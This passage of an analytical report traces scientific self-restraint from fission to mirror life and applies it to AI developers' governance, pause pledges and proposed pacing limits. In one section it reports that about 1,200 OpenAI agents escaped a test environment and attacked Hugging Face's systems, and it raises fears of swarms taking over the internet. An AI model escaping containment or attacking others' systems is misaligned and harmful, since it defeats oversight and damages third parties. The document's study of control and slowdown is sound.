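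Berg and Singer, who both helped to organise the meeting, reply that they left out ethical and legal questions deliberately, because the meeting was short, many applications were still speculative, and the urgent question was whether the experiments could make people ill. They also argue that their openness encouraged responsible public debate; 16 journalists attended the meeting. The public did get involved afterwards. Fredrickson, who was director of the NIH at the time, remembers five years of hearings, town meetings, draft laws and lawsuits.

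Both sides have a point. A narrow agenda probably made it possible to agree in four days, and biologists were well placed to answer questions about laboratory safety. But Weiner lists human genetic intervention among the subjects they excluded, and the field had no comparable system of control when such intervention became practical 40 years later.

### Human germline editing, 2015 to 2018

Germline editing changes the DNA of embryos, eggs or sperm, so that later generations inherit the change. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington said it would be "irresponsible to proceed" with it in patients until the risks were better assessed and there was "broad societal consensus", according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *International CRISPR summit ends in human genome editing slow down* (2015). The Chinese Academy of Sciences was one of the hosts.

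In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. The Genetic Literacy Project's *Why we need a 3-year moratorium on gene-edited babies* (2018) notes that he cited a 2017 report by the American academies as one reason to think he could go ahead. It disputes his reading of that report but also argues that the experts had been too permissive. Nobody was responsible for deciding when society had reached a consensus, so a scientist who wanted to go ahead could decide for himself.

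David Baltimore, who had helped to organise Asilomar and chaired the 2018 summit, called He Jiankui's case "a failure of self-regulation", according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *The Scandal and the Summit*. Dozens of countries already prohibited germline editing, so scientists' promises weren't the only restraint. But the work was easy to hide, and nobody could undo the births of the gene-edited children. He resembles the optimist in the unilateralist's curse, who acts alone when others hold back because they think the risks are too great.

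The summit's organisers condemned him but rejected a moratorium and called instead for a responsible path towards clinical trials. Four months later, some of the best-known people in gene editing, including signatories of the 2015 statement, asked for a global moratorium. MIT Technology Review's *CRISPR experts are calling for a global moratorium on heritable gene editing* (2019) reported that other groups were already looking into using the technology to enhance people.

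### Mirror life, 2024 to 2026

The molecules of living things have a handedness, like gloves. A mirror bacterium would be made of molecules with the opposite handedness, and immune systems and natural predators might not be able to deal with it. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned of the risks of creating one. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), several leading scientists who had worked toward creating one now agree that nobody should. The German government's biosafety committee examined the 38 scientists' analysis and supported its main findings.

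At a fiftieth-anniversary meeting at Asilomar in February 2025, nearly 100 experts signed a statement against creating mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. A UNESCO committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. Firm rules have come more slowly. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that Britain's main public research funder has only added the subject to its guidance on research that people might misuse.

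The restraint has held so far, but it has been easy to maintain. No laboratory can yet make a mirror organism, and most experts think one is 10 to 30 years away, according to GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026). Carnegie finds that forgoing mirror life means giving up few benefits, whereas nuclear weapons gave countries a strategic advantage. Scientists have more reason to pursue the intermediate steps, because mirror molecules could make useful drugs. BBC Science Focus quotes a March 2026 finding by the UN's scientific advisory board that "the ability to develop [mirror life] is growing", with mirror enzymes already made.

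An immunologist quoted by AAI (2025), the American Association of Immunologists, also questioned the science and thought the warning included too little about how immune systems and existing drugs might offer protection. Once the technique works, a researcher who shares that view could ignore the warning, as He Jiankui ignored warnings against creating gene-edited babies.

### Why some restraint held

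| | Fission, 1939 | Fission, 1940 | Recombinant DNA | Germline editing | Mirror life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | Two groups with the key result | American fission laboratories | Laboratories in America and Europe | Unknown number of laboratories and clinics | None able to do it yet |
| Who could defect | Either group | Any author or editor | Any laboratory with the technique | Any team with the technique and willing parents | Nobody yet |
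| Who paid | No common funder | No common funder | Mostly the NIH in America | No common funder | No common funder |
| Visibility | Low until publication | High, since papers went through journals | High, through grant proposals | Low until the announcement | Fairly high, since early steps appear in print |
| Who enforced the rule | Nobody | Physicists, through journal editors | The NIH, through grants | National laws in some countries | Nobody yet |
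| Result | Failed within weeks | Held, while America built the bomb | Held until the rules became unnecessary | Failed within three years | Holding, but untested |

Scientists managed to restrain research in 1940 and from 1974 to 1976, when they could work through something nearly every researcher needed. Breit's committee used the journals, and the NIH used its grants. British and American journals would probably have helped Szilard in 1939 too, but his plan still depended on Joliot's consent. The germline statement depended on every researcher's restraint, so one person's refusal was enough to defeat it.

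The successful rules also required less of scientists. Biologists paused certain experiments for seven months, then did most of them under safer conditions. Physicists delayed publication in return for a promise of credit later. In the terms used for AGI, these rules changed how scientists worked and how fast knowledge spread. The germline statement, which failed, concerned whether anyone should do the work at all, and it had no end date. That kind of rule has a better chance with mirror life, because the warning came before anyone could create it or had much to lose by stopping.

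### How far the comparison carries over to AI

The leading AI developers get their money from investors and customers, so no committee of scientists can cut off their funding. Like the NIH rules, their safety frameworks match precautions to risk, but the companies write and enforce the frameworks themselves. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* argues that commercial rivals rarely restrain themselves, though scientific rivals may be able to. Its example is Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus.

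Biologists had commercial motives too, as the Stanford patent shows, but they paused before there was a large industry to protect, whereas AI companies already have one. At the recent rate of progress, an AI company that stopped for seven months while its rivals continued would fall about as far behind as Moonshot was behind OpenAI in April 2026.

Secrecy would also achieve less now than in 1940. The leading companies already keep many of their methods secret, and their rivals still catch up within months. Withholding a method may slow outsiders, as withholding the carbon result may have slowed the Germans, but it doesn't slow the company that already has the method.

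AI development, at least at the frontier, is easier to monitor than germline editing was, because training a leading model takes an enormous data centre and scarce chips, while a team can edit an embryo in an ordinary laboratory. Franck and his colleagues looked for a similar way to control nuclear weapons through their raw material. They proposed that inspectors ration uranium ore at the mines or account for every pound, and warned that "no paper agreement can be sufficient". They doubted that America could monopolise uranium, since the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the world's land and probably had its own. Advanced chips are easier to track than uranium because so few companies make them.

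An inspector can't tell from outside a data centre whether it is training a new model or serving customers. Another difference is that scientists ran the committees that oversaw fission papers and advised the NIH on recombinant DNA, whereas companies and governments control the supply of chips. AI researchers who want to use that supply to slow development would have to persuade those companies and governments, as Franck's committee tried to persuade the War Department in 1945.

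## Did safety-minded founders keep control of their own laboratories?

A founder trying to bind one company has a far easier task than a committee trying to bind a whole field. The founder can write the rules before the investors arrive, choose the directors and hire people who agree. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all had founders who tried to use this advantage to put safety ahead of profit. DeepMind's founders never got the legal independence they asked for. OpenAI's board used its power to dismiss the chief executive in November 2023, but gave in and agreed to his return five days later. Anthropic has a trust that can choose most of its directors, but the trust has never publicly opposed the company's management.

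### DeepMind asks for independence

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman sold DeepMind to Google in January 2014, reportedly for about £400 million. Google promised to set up an ethics board and not to use DeepMind's technology for military purposes. The Economist's magazine *1843* reported in 2019 that the founders also had a signed agreement giving the ethics board control of any AGI that DeepMind built. Google never said who sat on the board.

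The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind's founders had spent years negotiating with Google for a legal structure like that of a non-profit. They argued that no single corporation should control AI as powerful as they expected to build. Google ended the talks that year. DeepMind was in a weak position to insist, because it had lost £477 million in 2019 and Google's parent company had written off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debts. If it had left Google, it would have needed another source of money and computing power.

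Competition then brought DeepMind and Google closer together. In 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the combined team would make faster progress with Google's computing resources behind it. Hassabis runs the merged laboratory, so he gained influence inside Google despite failing to get independence from it.

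The promise about military use also weakened. Time reported in 2024 that about 200 DeepMind employees had signed a letter asking Google to end its military contracts. The next year Google revised its general AI principles and removed a pledge not to develop AI for weapons. Hassabis co-wrote the company's explanation that democracies should lead in AI at a time of global competition.

### OpenAI's founders argue about who would be in charge

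By 2017 OpenAI's founders had decided that their non-profit needed far more money for computing than donors would give, and they began negotiating over a for-profit company. Elon Musk wanted control of it. Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman told him, in the September 2017 email in which they also admitted to financial motives, that his proposed structure could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They wrote that he had said he didn't want that, but that the negotiations had shown how much control mattered to him. They also asked Sam Altman why he wanted so badly to be chief executive.

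Musk replied that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI unless the others committed to keeping it a non-profit. The talks collapsed, and he left the board in February 2018. Sutskever and Brockman had prevented Musk from taking control, but OpenAI still needed money.

Two months later OpenAI published its Charter, which included an unusual promise to stop competing with, and start helping, any project that shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. Dario Amodei, who wrote most of the Charter according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*, now runs Anthropic, the most obvious candidate for OpenAI's help.

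OpenAI has not publicly invoked the promise. The promise would be easy to avoid, because OpenAI itself judges whether a rival shares its values, takes safety seriously and is close enough to AGI. Each company can sincerely believe that it is more careful than its rivals.

In March 2019 OpenAI, a non-profit, created a company to raise money from investors, saying it would need to spend billions of dollars on computing and staff. The non-profit's board governed the company and owed investors no duty to maximise profit. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the non-profit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July.

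### Five days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the board fired Altman, saying only that he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft and other investors pressed for his return. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, as Gioino (2026) recounts in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*. Many held valuable shares in OpenAI, which was worth more than $80 billion. Altman returned within five days, and all but one of his fellow directors left the board.

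The board had the legal power to do what it did. But the staff could move to Microsoft, which already had the computers they needed for their work, and their departure would have left the directors in control of very little.

OpenAI and its critics disagree about whether the board fired Altman over safety. In March 2024 OpenAI reported that an outside law firm had investigated the firing and found that trust between the board and Altman had broken down, and that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the decision. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, think the directors acted at least partly because they believed OpenAI's safety mission required it. Former directors testified in 2026 that Altman had misled them. The two accounts are closer than they first appear, because directors can't oversee safety if they can't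 trust what the chief executive tells them.

Fried and Reiter, both at Harvard, compare the episode with a dispute at Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it let independent directors, who chose their own successors, protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 these directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel. Unilever overrode them the next year and gave the licensee what it needed to keep selling there permanently. The directors' decision had cost investors billions and brought about what they were trying to prevent.

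Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble" and say OpenAI's directors caused it too. Altman stayed, the board lost its most safety-minded members, and several leading safety researchers later left, some of them to start competitors. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on aligning superintelligence, resigned in May 2024, saying safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He then moved to Anthropic.

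Lawyers usually worry that mission-minded directors will do too little, because the company needs investors' money. Fried and Reiter add that such directors may also do too much and lose everything. But their paper is based on only two failures, and Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes it covers. Nobody knows what OpenAI would have done if its board had never acted. The board also explained itself badly, and a better prepared one might have kept more of the staff on its side.

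### The restructuring of 2025

The cap on profits did not last. OpenAI wanted to raise much more money, and in December 2024 it proposed turning the business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors may weigh a stated public purpose against profit. Under this plan, the non-profit would have given up control. After talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the non-profit would stay in charge.

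OpenAI completed the change that October. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the company, and its Safety and Security Committee can veto decisions about safety. The Foundation also received shares worth $130 billion at the time, according to SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026). In exchange, investors got ordinary shares with no cap on their profits. OpenAI says the arrangement lets its mission and commercial success advance together.

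Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology used to exclude AGI, and OpenAI's board had sole authority to decide when AGI had arrived, and so when the company's largest investor would be shut out. The board lost that sole authority under the 2025 agreement. An independent panel must now check any announcement of AGI, and Microsoft may use OpenAI's models until 2032 even if they count as AGI.

Fried told Gioino that Altman had chosen the current board and that nearly every director of the Foundation also sits on the company's board, so to block a company decision they would have to veto their own. Fried expects nothing drastic from them soon, but he thinks a future board could fire the chief executive, as the board did in 2023, since investors still have no way to remove the board. He is less concerned than some critics that OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement, because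 the attorneys general still require the Foundation to attend to safety. He also suspects that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to relax the agreement if it hindered a stock-market listing.

OpenAI restructured because it needed money and computing power. Pressure from the attorneys general preserved the Foundation's control, at least in legal form. They succeeded where the 2023 board had failed, probably because OpenAI could not restructure over their objections and its staff could not pressure them by threatening to quit.

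### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk sued in 2024, arguing that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves by turning a charity into a business. He asked the court to remove both men, reverse the restructuring and award damages, which news reports put at between $79 billion and $150 billion. OpenAI answered that his donations had no conditions and that it had restructured to keep up with Google DeepMind. Its lawyers also showed that Musk had himself proposed a for-profit company on the condition that he control it, as The Decoder reported in *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026).

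On 18 May 2026 a jury of nine in Oakland took less than two hours to reject Musk's claims, finding that he had waited too long to sue. The judge accepted the verdict at once. The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits* gives the time limits for suing as three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Musk said he had understood the full extent of the change only in 2023, and he announced an appeal. An antitrust claim against OpenAI and Microsoft remained open.

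OpenAI's lawyer called the case a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". Musk runs a competitor, xAI, which CNBC reported in 2025 had quietly given up its own legal status as a benefit corporation. But the jury decided only whether Musk had sued in time, so no court has decided whether OpenAI broke the promises its founders made to raise their first money. Future donors still don't know whether they could enforce such promises, even if they sued in time.

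### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders had all worked at OpenAI, and they designed their safeguards before they needed to raise the largest sums. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which allows but does not require its directors to put the public ahead of profit. Shareholders, unlike the public, can normally elect, remove and sue directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes how the company tried to correct this imbalance.

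The Trust has five members with no financial stake in Anthropic. They serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. The Trust holds Class T shares, which can't earn money but can elect directors. It could at first elect one of five directors, then two, and eventually three, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The company must also notify the Trust before taking certain major steps.

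Anthropic didn't expect the Trust to interfere in everyday business. The Trust's role was to make sure, for example, that managers had reason to check future models for catastrophic risks instead of only trying to reach the market first. The Trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly, so it would have to elect directors willing to do so or replace unwilling ones.

The company called this structure an experiment and included "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the Trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would grow as the Trust gained power. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a 2024 post, objected that Anthropic had not published the details and had never shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

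Fried and Reiter call the provisions a "kill switch" and think they make the Trust safer than OpenAI's board, since trustees who know investors can remove them will avoid fights they can't win. The provisions also make the trustees more likely to do too little. After Altman's firing, Anthropic's general counsel assured worried investors and clients that the same thing couldn't happen at Anthropic. If he was right, the Trust might also be unable to stop a chief executive in the emergencies it is meant for.

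Who the trustees are matters as much as their legal powers. Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, was one of the first five but left in 2024 for a government post. The other four came mostly from policy and charity work. Ben Bernanke, who became a trustee later, used to run the US Federal Reserve. Anthropic welcomed him for his judgement about economic disruption and described the Trust as a check on how the company develops and deploys AI. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not like an AI safety body.

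### The end of the pledge to pause

Anthropic also tried to bind itself in writing. Its 2023 safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, committed it to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. A new version took effect on 24 February 2026. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy relies more on published safety plans and risk reports.

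Anthropic argued that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused to make its models safer while others carried on without strong safeguards. The same prediction about rivals led its founders to start the company, and nobody in the trust game wants to slow down alone either. Dropping a promise that the company no longer thought it should keep had some merit, since outsiders might otherwise have relied on it.

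But the new condition requires a company to pause only when it is well ahead, and leads are now so short that it would seldom have to. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also objects that Anthropic never explained how it would decide to stop. It says that fundraising and competition probably influence the company's decisions more than its formal safety policies do.

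By its own account, Anthropic gave way mainly because of pressure from rivals. It could do so because it had made the promise to itself. Its board could change the policy after consulting the Trust, without asking anyone outside. If the trustees objected, they did not do so publicly. Anthropic can still choose to slow down, and in November 2026 it delayed training its next large model by at least six weeks, though no policy required it to.

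### Going public

Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). It used the listing to give its founders more influence, although a listing normally gives more to outside shareholders. A new company called Founder LLC holds a single Class F share for the founders, with 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to stockholders.

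The Trust kept its power to elect and remove a majority of the board. The founders' share decides the election of the other directors and most shareholder proposals. A majority of the seven founders directs how that share is voted, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, so four people can decide these votes. Each founder also has 1.6% of the votes through ordinary shares, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If all seven agree, they control 61.3% of the votes (50.1% through the founders' share plus 7 × 1.6% through ordinary shares).

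The change makes the kill switch much harder for outside investors to use. Even if every other shareholder voted together, they would have only 38.7%. In June, before the prospectus was public, Gioino could reasonably say that Wall Street could veto Anthropic's mission, but the founders are now an obstacle to that. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, however, the founders can themselves overrule the Trust if the employees side with them. Employees who aren't founders have their own class of shares, which lets them vote on only a few issues.

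OpenAI's staff had no vote in 2023 and got their way by threatening to leave. Anthropic has given its staff a formal role in a similar decision. If the trustees wanted to replace Amodei because he insisted on training a model they thought too dangerous, they could elect directors who would dismiss him. But the founders and employees might be able to overrule the Trust if most of them supported him. The Trust would have a better chance if the founders were divided.

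The founders' special share is meant to be temporary. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that if fewer than three founders remain in Founder LLC for 90 straight days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the founders' and employees' special shares disappear. The Trust would then have much more power, since its directors would still form a majority and no founder could outvote everyone else. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board would also divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, which makes a sudden takeover harder.

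Anthropic says its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The founders have promised 80% of their equity to charity, which reduces their personal interest in the share price. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC* notes a warning in the prospectus that the interests of the founders and the Trust may differ from those of other shareholders. Investors have therefore accepted that the company may sometimes forgo profit, and that a few people who believe they should build AGI can outvote nearly anyone who disagrees.

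Voting rules don't remove Anthropic's need for money. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion and its money in hand before the listing at $131 billion. Even with all the proceeds of the listing, it would have only about a quarter of what it has promised to spend. The rest must come from customers or new investors, who could turn to a rival if Anthropic fell behind. He also notes that the prospectus presents AI that improves AI as central to the business, and warns that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. A director who wanted to stop that work would be asking the company to give up its main commercial plan.

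### Jacob Coxon resigns

Some employees worried that the founders' safeguards could not withstand this pressure. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who worked on the early training of large models, resigned from Anthropic after about three years there and at OpenAI. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He thought many people at OpenAI hadn't really taken in the danger, and that people at Anthropic understood it but believed they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly.

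Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* adds that he still owned shares in OpenAI. He feared that the pressure to move fast would lead teams to skip steps, but he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead. His resignation is therefore weak evidence of misconduct, but better evidence of how the race looks to someone taking part in it.

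MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not immediately comment, though the company had recently said it was acting to put safety before speed when the two conflict. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied the next day that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one.

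Coxon and Hubinger agreed about the danger, but Coxon left Anthropic and Hubinger stayed. More than 100 million people saw Coxon's posts, and four days later Amodei published his first essay calling for the field to slow down, though the timing doesn't show that Coxon caused it. Anthropic lost one researcher, a far smaller harm than the mass departure OpenAI faced in 2023. Safety-minded employees might have similar power if hundreds of them acted together, but they would have to give up a great deal of money and trust that others wouldn't take their jobs.

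### The powers that remain

| Who holds the power | What they can do in late 2026 | What limits it | Known use against commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's founders | No known power independent of Google | Google owns the company | None |
| OpenAI Foundation | Appoints all directors; its committee can veto safety decisions | Nearly all its directors also sit on the company's board | The earlier non-profit board fired Altman in 2023, then reversed it |
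| Anthropic's Trust | Elects and removes most directors | Founders and employees together can overrule it, in Mowshowitz's reading | None |
| Anthropic's founders | Cast 50.1% of votes on most matters through one share | The Trust chooses most of the board | None by a shareholder vote |

Altman's firing is the only known case in which people outside management used one of these powers against a laboratory's commercial interest. The companies have delayed models and given up revenue at other times, but their executives chose to do so and could have decided otherwise.

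A power can have influence even if nobody uses it. Managers may drop a plan because they expect the trustees to object, and the public would never hear about it. Fried expects Anthropic's Trust to work this way, pushing the company in a certain direction without going too far. He also says it would need 10 or 15 years of success before others might copy it. Sutskever and former technology chief Mira Murati both left OpenAI to found AI companies, and neither adopted a comparable structure.

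A trust that worked perfectly would still bind only one company. Fried and Reiter expect other developers to rush into any profitable work that a more careful one gives up, so they think society would benefit little unless most of the industry had such guardians. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about its pledge to pause. Its founders wrote the rules and kept most of the votes, but they still don't think they can stop for long while their rivals carry on.

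## Can the leading developers slow down together?

Anthropic's leaders don't think they can stop for long while their rivals carry on. The obvious answer is for all the developers to slow down at the same time. Many people in the field have assumed that competitors could never agree to this, but Katja Grace thinks these people gave up on the idea too early.

### A handful of people

In 2022 Grace complained that people who feared AGI would happily spend years trying to design a safe superintelligence, yet dismissed slowing AI down as too ambitious. She pointed out that societies often hold back valuable technologies. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Coordination also doesn't always need a treaty. Hardly anyone eats sand, because few people think it would do them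 good, and developers could likewise avoid building a kind of AI that they believed would ruin them. She also suspected that people treated every economic pressure as irresistible, and so saw no difference between a temporary delay and none.

In *An easy coordination problem?*, Grace (2026) names four people who say AI is a huge risk while racing to build it: Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei. She asks what would stop them if they decided together to pause. She points out that they are rich, clever and powerful, and that one of them has been a world team champion at Diplomacy, a board game about negotiation. She accepts that China's leader would also have to agree, but asks whether he is beyond reason or incentives. She feels that the four are not trying as hard as they could to coordinate.

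One reply is that a chief executive who stops can be replaced. Google could replace Hassabis, who runs one of its divisions. Amodei is safer, since he and his co-founders hold most of the votes at Anthropic. OpenAI's 2023 crisis is ambiguous evidence. The staff forced the directors to take back the chief executive they had fired, so a chief executive who wanted to pause might have more power than a board that wanted to. But those employees also owned shares that a pause could make less valuable, so they might not support one.

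Investors might object too, especially at Anthropic, which has promised to buy far more computing than it can yet pay for. But Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 9% on the day in November when it announced that it was delaying its next model. This suggests that investors don't object to every delay, although one day's trading is weak evidence. Amodei's essay announcing the delay also called for laws to slow his rivals, which may have contributed to the rise.

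The companies just behind the leaders are a harder problem. Grace's list leaves out Mark Zuckerberg, whose company, Meta, would catch up within three or four months if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google stopped. If Meta and Musk's company also stopped, the pause could last six to eight months before the best Chinese developers caught up. Five people might be enough for a pause of that length, but a longer one would need China to join.

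All four people Grace named soon said they wanted to slow down. Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed versions of the idea within hours, according to Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026). Zuckerberg responded without endorsing it. He argued that companies already have a strong incentive to fix their models because nobody will buy a dangerous product, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*.

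### What the employees asked for

In June, Anthropic had already suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, loosely modelled on missile treaties, according to Scientific American. In July, employees of several frontier developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,171 signatures. They asked the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

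They asked for the means to slow down in case the world needed them, but didn't say in the statement that anyone should slow down yet. They were concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. They warned that this might make development too fast for people to understand or control the results, while every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone.

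Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta and Thinking Machines and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. The signatories agreed that there should be a way to slow down, but their personal comments suggest that some wanted to use it now and others may never want to. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted the companies to start designing the mechanisms themselves, before the government became involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was in a "deadly race" and had to slow it down to survive. Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, asked for responsible and thoughtful development and didn't mention slowing down. Christian Ryan of Anthropic, who isn't American, thought the liberties of the free world depended on an effort backed by the United States.

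### Amodei's plan

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down now. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was an attack in July, when about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a legal guide by the law firm Holland & Knight. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet.

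He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He now thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. By pacing he meant giving companies enough time to make each model safe and letting outsiders confirm that they had done so, without halting training altogether. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators continuing access close to an employee's.
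2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, and to verify them.

Anthropic took the first step alone, but the second requires about five companies to agree on specific measures. According to Holland & Knight, Amodei suggested that they might limit the computing power used in training, the structure of training runs, or the use of AI to improve AI. The firm also describes possible checkpoints. For example, a model that could break into software by itself at a certain rate would have to pass specified alignment tests before its developer went further.

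By 30 November Amodei was asking for legislation. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports his view that self-regulation isn't enough, since one company that breaks the rules could endanger everyone. His five principles would apply only to frontier developers:

- A developer assesses the risks whenever it starts training a new frontier model or using one internally, as well as before release, and reports serious incidents.
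- Government agencies or licensed outsiders test and audit the models, and regulators can block their training, use or release.
- Every frontier developer accepts embedded evaluators.
- A much more capable new model may not help to build the next one for the first 60 to 90 days, except through safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
- Regulators can stop a developer from training or deploying a model that passes a capability threshold without a matching improvement in safety.

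Amodei prefers the last rule to a cap on computing power, but he leaves the thresholds to an agency and suggests none himself. The waiting period is the most concrete of the five. He compares it to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reactor from running out of control.

A simple calculation supports the comparison. Suppose researchers must wait *w* days before using each new model, and then need *d* days of its help to build the next. They can produce at most 365 / (*w* + *d*) generations a year.

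| Help needed from each model | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 30 days | 12 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 7 days | 52 | 17 | 5.4 | 3.8 |

The 90-day wait makes little difference while research is slow, but a very large one if automation makes research fast. Even if the research took no time, the wait would limit a company to about four generations of models a year. It wouldn't limit how much better each generation was, and researchers could keep using the previous model during the wait. A company might also avoid the wait by training a series of slightly better models, none of which counted as "much more capable" than the last.

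Anthropic is testing a shorter wait. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that after the company finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research on making later models more capable. Anthropic had recently been finishing a new internal model every month or two. At that rate, a wait of 60 to 90 days would often keep a model out of this research until after its successor was finished.

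Amodei still rejects a full pause, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. Mowshowitz would like him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone who matters. The answer would be useful because a company that refuses to pause alone may still join an agreement, unless it thinks a pause is bad even when everyone joins.

### OpenAI's proposed limit

Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* a few hours after Amodei's second essay. It calls for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, which would rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Developers would also have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each capability threshold. Altman and Brockman think even a perfectly aligned system could be beyond human control if people couldn't understand it.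 So their proposal goes further than Amodei's in one respect, since he would let capabilities rise without a ceiling as long as safety kept up. Altman called the proposal a high-level idea whose details would matter a great deal, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

OpenAI suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Language models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model's log-perplexity is the average of −log *p* over a test text, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. A lower figure means better predictions. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's results in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* explains that the test text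 was a snapshot of OpenAI's own computer code. The probabilities in this table are geometric averages, calculated on the assumption that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Probability of the correct token | Ability that Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
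| A recent model | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Unknown |

Pachocki proposes that developers promise not to cross a shared limit until they can monitor AI well enough. They might first have to replace today's monitoring method, which is to read a model's written reasoning. He expects new abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't say what number the limit should be.

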